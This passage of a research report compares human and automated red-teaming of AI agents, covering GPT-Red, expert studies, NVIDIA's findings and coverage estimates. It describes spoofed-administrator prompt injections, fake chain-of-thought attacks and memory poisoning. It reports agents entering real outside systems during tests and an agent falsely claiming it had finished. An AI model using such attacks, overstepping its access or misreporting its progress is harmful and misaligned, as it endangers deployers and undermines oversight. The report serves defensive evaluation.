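The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the Gray Swan competition.

According to the accompanying paper, OpenAI started from a dataset of scenarios that already contained attacks written by people. It removed each attack, had GPT-Red write a new one, and compared the average success rates. So the human figure appears to be the average success rate of the stored attacks, not the share of scenarios that people could break.

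The competition's records support this reading. The organisers collected successful attacks, keeping at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. The collection includes 109 that worked on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%) on that model. The 13% figure also can't be the success rate per attempt in the contest, because no model's rate there was above 8.5%.

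Many of the stored attacks had probably been written for other models. An attack that had worked on a GPT model usually had at least an even chance of working on that model again, so a set written for GPT-5.1 should have scored far above 13%. Only 4% of the 2,679 attacks in the organisers' collection came from attempts on GPT-5.1, and the largest groups came from attempts on much weaker models. If OpenAI used this collection or one like it, the 13% mostly measures how well old attacks work on a new model. People attacking GPT-5.1 directly might have done much better.

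The budgets also differed. GPT-Red could test and revise attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. Contestants could also test their attacks, but on whichever model they were attacking at the time. In its description of the comparison, OpenAI does not give the number of human attempts or say whether GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user, as the contest's usually did.

GPT-Red's lead comes partly from its ability to test and revise attacks and partly from its special training. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, its success rate was about the same as that of the stored human attacks. It did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries.

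In a separate experiment, OpenAI compared an attacking model that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each query before making the next. For the same number of queries, the model with feedback succeeded more often, and its lead was largest when the number of queries was high.

The comparison is strong evidence that GPT-Red can break most of these scenarios on GPT-5.1, but weak evidence about how it would compare with people who had the same target, feedback and time. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, and that people may find situations or classes of attack that it misses.

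### GPT-Red outside the benchmark

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. According to OpenAI, the attack used invented metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

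This is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score, because GPT-Red didn't have full knowledge of the live system. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, and an outside attacker would first have had to build such a simulation.

In another test, GPT-Red had to make a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten scenarios that were absent from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

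Neither test included humans, and an experienced person might have succeeded in both. The Codex result shows the value of training an attacker specially, and the vending machine result shows that its attacks can transfer from a simulation to a live agent.

### Seven experts and two programs

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results from paid specialists, whose effort is easier to measure than a crowd's. Seven experienced red-teamers worked on banking tasks from AgentDojo for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They could read the agent's replies and see which tools it had called. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, about 20 an hour, and 386 of these succeeded against at least one model.

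Two programs also produced attacks. One used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write short endings for a fixed attack template. In the other, copies of DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro wrote complete templates and revised them after seeing the target's responses. The pooled results count a task as broken if any attack from the experts or the programs worked.

The table shows the results for attacks given to the model as ordinary text, without the researchers' image defence. Each task pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal.

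| Target | Tasks broken by the experts' attacks | Tasks broken by all attacks pooled | Did the programs develop attacks on this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 42 (14.3%) | 6 of 42 (14.3%) | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 of 42 (47.6%) | 35 of 42 (83.3%) | Yes |

The study reports percentages, from which the counts can be calculated. Zhang and colleagues state that the pooled results cover 45 tasks, including three that the experts never attempted. But one of those results, 14.3%, is impossible with 45 tasks, since six successes would be 13.3% and seven 15.6%. All four pooled percentages match whole numbers out of 42, so the two columns probably cover the same 42 tasks.

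Adding the programs' attacks made no difference for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the experts had an advantage because they could work on those two models directly. The programs had developed their attacks on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and two other models, and the researchers only replayed them on the stronger pair. Attacks seldom transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but none of the attacks collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

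GPT-5.4 mini is the more informative case because both the experts and the programs attacked it. The programs' attacks broke 15 tasks on which every expert attack had failed. The pooled figures don't show how many tasks only the experts broke, so they are not enough to determine which group did better overall.

On Haiku 4.5, the experts broke 97.6% of the tasks, which left almost none for the programs to add. The reinforcement-learning program averaged only 5.6% on the same model, but the two figures are not comparable. The experts' figure counts a task as broken if any of hundreds of attacks worked, while the program's is an average over a wider set of tasks that included office work. The program was also weak by current standards, since its attacking model had 1.5 billion weights and could add at most 30 tokens.

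The experts' scores are also higher than one person would achieve in an afternoon, because each task faced all 386 strategies that had worked somewhere. This makes Opus 4.7's defence more impressive, since 36 of its 42 tasks withstood all of them.

### Why the results conflict

The three direct comparisons gave each side very different resources.

| Comparison | People | Automated attacker | What they could see |
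|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Up to several hundred per scenario, each with their own attempts | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | People saw the agent's reasoning and tool use. The search received the agent's output and a score from 1 to 10. |
| OpenAI | Stored attacks from an earlier contest | Repeated tests on the target before a final attack | GPT-Red sometimes saw the target's full record, including the probability of each token. |
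| Zhang and colleagues | Seven experts with 144 hours and 2,894 submissions | 200 tries per task for one program, and 225 templates per model for the other | Experts saw replies and tool use. The programs received scores, and one could also read replies. |

Human attackers did best where many took part. A crowd's result depends heavily on its few most able members, and a small hired team may not include one. In the Gray Swan competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person supplied all 63 attacks in a group based on a single template, which presented the conversation as a simulation. The template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The models might have looked safer if that person had not entered.

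Access to the target's reasoning cannot explain the whole pattern. It probably helped GPT-Red, but participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues could also watch the agent's reasoning, and they had the best collective result of any human group. OpenAI's human figure comes from attacks on the Gray Swan models, most of which did no separate reasoning for attackers to watch.

The attacking models differ even more in strength. For their search, Nasr and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions and feedback but did not train it as an attacker. OpenAI built GPT-Red from a later, stronger model and trained it heavily as an attacker. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what the best automated attackers can do now.

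Current human ability is just as hard to judge from the GPT-Red comparison. The experts hired by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on some tasks against GPT-5.5, a much newer target than GPT-5.1, but the automated attackers in that study were far weaker than GPT-Red. None of these studies compares GPT-Red with live experts on the same target. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a good program now does about as well as a capable individual when the scenario and goal are fixed in advance, and takes less effort to run again.

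### Whether each side finds attacks the other misses

An automated search can break more scenarios than a person without finding any new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues looked through their search's attempts and found many encodings, languages, file formats and disguises, but at a glance noticed no entirely new strategy. The search kept trying ideas that people had already published, in many different forms.

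GPT-Red's best-known discovery is an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning, which OpenAI credits to an early version of the program. But people were using the same basic idea at about the same time, so it is not an attack that only a machine could discover. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in the Gray Swan competition, held in late 2025, into 27 strategies, and "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate. Participants had used it in nearly 14,000 attempts, 4.3% of which succeeded. Language models did much of the sorting and the category is broad, so it may include cruder versions of the attack than GPT-Red's.

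The 15 extra tasks on GPT-5.4 mini are better evidence that programs can succeed where experts fail. However, a slightly reworded version of a familiar trick can be enough to succeed on a task, so the count does not show whether the programs found new kinds of attack. Some of their attacks do look unlike a person's work. The reinforcement-learning program ended attacks on two different models with the same few words, which resemble a note about unfinished work and mention neither a tool nor an account. A person would have little reason to try this ending. It succeeded in the examples that Zhang and colleagues describe, though they do not present it as a general method.

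The simulation template is the best evidence for human attackers, because one participant's idea worked on many models and tasks. No automated attacker took part in that contest, so nobody knows whether a program would have found the template too. The experts' successes on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have the same limitation.

These studies also specify the scenario, the harmful action and where the attacker may plant text. This suits automated attackers, which need a definite goal and an automatic check. But the studies don't test how well attackers work out what could go wrong, and OpenAI expects that people may still find things there that GPT-Red overlooks.

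Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise strategies and programs carry them out, but their own figures don't yet support this combination. Users who relied only on scripts solved 76.9% of the challenges they tried, compared with 63.1% for users who mixed scripts with typing. People may have switched methods mainly when a challenge was hard, which would lower the success rate for mixing even if mixing helped.

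## Which failures of a whole agent system each kind of testing finds

A company that tests its own agent has to decide where to look. The agent runs with somebody's permissions, on a network, within reach of stored passwords, and any of these can be the weak point even if the model resists every planted instruction.

### Weak points outside the model

In 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA published the findings of its red team, which had spent six months attacking agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that exploitable agents usually had the same faults:

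- Too many people could give them orders.
- They had tools that could run any code.
- Nothing limited their outgoing network connections.
- They could read passwords and access keys stored as plain text.

Missing access control was the most common fault. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. Adversarial training would not help much here, because a request from the wrong employee can look exactly like a request from the right one.

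Fixing one fault in an agent system does not make up for leaving another. Where a company had restricted outgoing connections, NVIDIA's testers had to work entirely through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still often obtain secrets, because the agent could read them and repeat them in its chat replies. NVIDIA also found that warnings in the agent's instructions and second models that review its actions were unreliable. Like the NCSC, it recommends limits that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

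Agents that keep files between tasks can also be attacked through those files. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that save standing instructions, notes about the user and reusable skills, and load them again for later tasks. An email or web page may get such an agent to save a harmful instruction, which then takes effect during an unrelated task. A tester who resets the agent after every trial will not see that later effect.

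The table gives an invented example of a failure in each part of a system.

| Part of the system | Example of a failure | What a tester needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent obeys an instruction planted in an email | Attack text and a check on the agent's actions |
| Access | Any employee can give orders to an agent that holds a manager's login | A second account and a list of who should have access |
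| Tools | A tool meant for running tests can run any program | A record of what each tool can really do |
| Network | The agent can send data to any outside address | A view of its outgoing connections |
| Secrets | An access key sits in a file the agent can read | A search of the agent's surroundings |
| Memory | A false note saved on Monday changes a payment on Friday | Trials that continue over several tasks |
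| Business rules | The agent grants two refunds for one order | The owner's refund policy |

A program can check much of this, such as whether the agent can reach an outside address. Access and business rules are harder to check this way because they depend on what the owner intended. A tester who only sends attack text and records whether the agent obeys it tests little beyond the first row.

### Success rates and coverage

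A testing method that succeeds more often may still cover less of the system. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated methods on four recent agents, each with access to 914 tools in 30 simulated services. It measured how many of each method's scenarios ended in harm and how many of the tools the agents used at least once.

| Method | Scenarios that ended in harm | Tools used at least once |
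|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% |
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% |

STAC caused harm about four times as often as TRACE but reached far fewer tools, so a developer who chose between them by success rate would leave more of the system untested.

STAC and TRACE rely on a language model to propose combinations of actions, and Jung and colleagues argue that models tend to propose combinations familiar from their training. X-AgentRed starts by listing what each tool needs to run, what it changes and what harm it could do. It links two tools when one produces something the other needs. It then picks a tool that could cause a certain harm and works backwards along the links to build a chain of actions. Finally, a language model writes a realistic situation and a harmless user request to fit the chain.

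In one example, a user asks the agent to email the week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, exports the file and sends it. Every step is permitted, but together they send an internal report outside the company.

The share of tools used is a rough guide to the share of weaknesses found, because a tool counts as used after a single harmless call and one tool can be involved in many different failures. X-AgentRed's runs also contained nearly three times as many tool calls as STAC's, which probably explains some of its wider tool coverage. Jung and colleagues ran each configuration once, and even their method left 58.5% of the tools unused.

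A wide variety of attacks also doesn't necessarily cover many weaknesses. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models each make 100 attacks on the same server, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies but broke into all three services in only 56 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48 strategies and broke into all three in 85 runs. All of these strategies were directed at the same three services, so almost every run could use a new strategy without revealing a new weakness.

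The runs also show that a single test may reveal little. The model qwen2.5-coder:14b broke into all three services in only 25 runs, and in 52 it prematurely reported that it had finished. It tried passwords found on one service against another in 57% of runs, GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, and the other two models never did. Erdem cannot tell whether this difference comes from the models themselves, because the set-up let some of them see more of their earlier work.

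Success during a search for attacks can also be a poor guide to success on new cases. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that records a proposed explanation for why each attack works and what evidence would disprove it. When the component that reviews these explanations was removed, success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on cases held back from the search fell by 17.8 percentage points. The tester's 117 explanations formed eight families of weakness. Some recurred across agents, but others appeared only in particular settings, so good coverage of one agent does not guarantee good coverage of another.

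Testers can at least record which kinds of attack they have tried. AutoRedClaw sorts its attacks by nine risks, twelve strategies, two stages and five kinds of stored file, which makes 1,080 combinations. Without guidance, its generator tended to repeat a few familiar pairings, so the program counts the attacks in each combination and directs new ones to those with few attacks. The resulting benchmark has 330 cases, so it covers less than a third of the combinations. People also chose the categories, and counting attacks within them cannot reveal a risk that they left out.

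### Estimating what both teams missed

According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted a method called capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults a code inspection had missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of animals in a wood, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

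Suppose a human team finds 20 weaknesses in an agent system, a program working separately finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The program found half of the weaknesses on the human team's list. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. In general:

estimated total = (found by people × found by the program) / found by both

One team found 20 weaknesses, the other found 15, and 10 were found by both, so the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 distinct weaknesses, so they probably missed about five.

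The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, because it divides by zero. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a version by Chapman that adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. Chapman's version gives 29.5 in this example.

Both versions assume that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is safe for agents. Suppose a system has 40 weaknesses in two groups of 20. The table shows the average results if each team finds 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

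| Situation | Found by people | Found by the program | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams are good at the same group | 20 | 20 | 16.4 | 24 | 40 |
| Each team is good at a different group | 20 | 20 | 3.6 | 111 | 40 |

The formula underestimates how many weaknesses remain when the teams share a blind spot, giving almost none when there are about 16. It overestimates the number when the teams have different strengths, giving about 75 when there are fewer than four. An automated attacker trained on attacks that people wrote may well share their blind spots. Pairing a program that tests planted text with people who study permissions would be closer to using teams with different strengths.

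El-Emam and Laitenberger found the first problem in simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. When all the defects were easy to find and both inspectors were good, Chapman's version had a median error of zero. When a third of the defects were hard to find, its estimate was typically 27% too low, and when two-thirds were hard, 53% too low. They still found it useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because a poor estimate can lead to the right decision. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors.

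The overlap is harder to measure in agent testing. The teams first have to remove false alarms from both lists and agree on when two reports describe the same weakness. The system also has to stay the same between tests, which is unlikely if the developer updates the model or fixes faults as they are reported. With one human team and one program, the overlap is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If it is small, either many weaknesses remain to be found or the team and the program have different strengths, and either is a reason to keep using both.

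### Ten professionals and an AI agent

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports what ten professionals and several AI agents found when they attacked the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents included two versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models. Each professional had up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work. They ranked the professionals and agents by a score that rewarded serious and technically difficult finds.

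| Tester | Rank | Valid finds | False alarms | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 1 | 13 | 0 | $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 2 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 | 5 | $18 |

The low $18 rate for AI testing applies only to the version of the agent that came seventh, and nearly half of that version's reports were false alarms. The version that came second cost about as much as a typical professional. Neither figure includes the cost of the person who watched the agent throughout, ready to stop it. The professionals as a group were much more accurate, with only two invalid reports out of 71.

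The professionals and ARTEMIS each found vulnerabilities that the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a point-and-click web interface. ARTEMIS had trouble using such interfaces, so it reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals could. The professionals gave up because modern browsers would not open the server's page, whose encryption was out of date. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, so it did not need a browser.

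ARTEMIS also followed up several leads at once, running up to eight models in parallel, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. People were better at building on what they found, while ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness immediately and look elsewhere. When given hints about four weaknesses it had missed, the GPT-5 version found each at least once. This suggests that its main difficulty was noticing the weaknesses, not exploiting them.

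The professionals together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but no one person found more than 13. Most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. So little overlap suggests, by capture-recapture reasoning, that many more remained undiscovered.

The study used models from 2025, and newer agents can operate a screen, which removes some of the handicap ARTEMIS had. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and the university's staff allowed suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that human testers and AI agents miss different things than it does about which is better now.

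In a later study, *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the security firm Ethiack, used newer models but no human testers. They ran three AI testing systems on three deliberately vulnerable programs in which security researchers had listed 108 vulnerabilities. No system found all of a program's vulnerabilities in one run. Combining three runs of one system, Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled the share it found, and its reports stayed fairly accurate. Another system, PentAGI, used the same model but accumulated so many false alarms that its combined results scored worse than its average single run on a measure that gives extra weight to accuracy.

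One of the programs came from a set of hacking challenges that a tester normally passes by obtaining a single hidden text. The researchers listed 20 vulnerabilities in the program, but a tester could have passed the original challenge by finding a small fraction of them.

### What testers are told to look for

Some of the differences between human and automated results may come from the instructions given to the testers and models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people usually begin with an objective, which can be as open as making the AI behave badly. They may suggest topics to explore and often list things testers must not do. Instructions for models usually assign a role and a goal, such as writing prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards.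 They often tell the model to disregard ethical limits, and they fix the format of its answers.

A person with an open objective may report a problem nobody had thought of, while a model with a fixed goal will mostly produce more attempts at that goal. But people may also be forbidden to test areas that are open to machines, and those areas stay untested by people however skilled they are. A comparison of the two can therefore reflect differences in their instructions as well as in their ability.

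Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by rewriting those from five human red-teaming exercises in 45 ways and giving them all to the same attacking model. The model made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Instructions that named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they explicitly defined it. A second test with a more advanced model gave similar results.

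The experiment used only models as attackers, so it does not show how people would respond to the same changes. The review is better evidence that people and machines receive different assignments. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions decides which risks an exercise can cover, even when a machine does the attacking.

### Failures with no attacker

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had entered real outside systems during tests. The agents were working on tasks their developers had set, and no outside attacker was directing them.

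A prompt-injection test would probably not have revealed this behaviour, whether a person or a program wrote the attacks, because an agent can refuse every planted instruction and still go too far in pursuing its own task. A red team that examines the whole system, as NVIDIA's does, might have found an open network connection or an excessive permission. Finding either would have shown that escape was possible, but not that an agent would do it. The developers' own tests did expose the behaviour, but only by letting it affect real systems.

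Testers can look for such failures by giving agents ordinary work and watching what they do. X-AgentRed partly does this, because its user requests are harmless and its list of possible harms includes unauthorised access. But many of its scenarios may involve an attacker, since its list of causes includes prompt injection and altered memory. It also confines agents to simulated services, so someone has to think of the outside system and add it to the simulation before an agent can reach it.

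Another approach is to sample ordinary use and estimate how often something new goes wrong. The classic method, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 60 types have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 sessions, there is about a 3% chance (60/2,000) that the next session will produce a new type.

This estimate varies by chance, so a developer who checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks low may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. The method resembles a series of bets that new failures have become rare. The bettor loses money whenever a new type of failure appears and wins some after each session without one. Large winnings are strong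 evidence that new failures have become rare.

They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 types of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is modest assurance for a widely used agent, because a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,045 sessions (0.9999³⁰⁴⁵), however serious it is.

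The guarantee also applies only if the test tasks resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. Attackers choose unusual inputs, so sampling ordinary sessions cannot replace red-teaming. Sampling can also miss failures in ordinary use. Li, Hays and colleagues, for example, treated every session with a high success score as free of failures, so they could have missed an agent that completed its task by entering a system it should have left alone.

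### What automated testing leaves to people

Someone has to decide what to test before a human or automated attacker can begin. NVIDIA most often found agents that answered too many people, a problem that a test can't find if it only varies the text an agent reads. The choice of what to test also depends on what the owner would most regret losing, which a program can't learn from the code alone.

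People also have to decide what counts as harm. Sharing a document may be normal collaboration or a leak, depending on whether the recipient should have it. Jung and colleagues have language models judge the outcomes, but people compiled the harm categories the models use. Li, Hays and colleagues leave the developer to define when two failures count as different, and a coarse definition makes a system seem fully explored sooner.

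Automated scores need checking too. An early draft of Erdem's study reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had refused to continue in 42% of runs, but a full review of the logs showed that the supposed refusals were outages in Anthropic's service, which had cut 39 runs short. Conde and colleagues describe the opposite risk, in which an automatic scorer marks a real vulnerability as a false alarm because it is missing from the experts' list. They therefore recommend that experts regularly review findings that match nothing on the list.

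Jung and colleagues read all 192 runs that their judges had marked as harmful and found no sign that the tester had tricked the judges. Checking only these reported successes is not enough, because it cannot detect harmful runs that the judges marked as safe. If 200 of 10,000 runs are harmful and a judge catches 180 with no false alarms, a person who reads 500 of the remaining 9,820 at random can expect to find about one of the 20 that the judge missed.

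*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts audit a sample from different groups of results to estimate the rate of false alarms. To catch missed failures as well, Li, Hays and colleagues require that every true failure, including those the automatic judge marks as safe, have some chance of receiving a reliable label. One version of their method needed 896 reliable labels on average, compared with 3,045 when every session received one. But the developer had to run nearly three times as many sessions (8,943).
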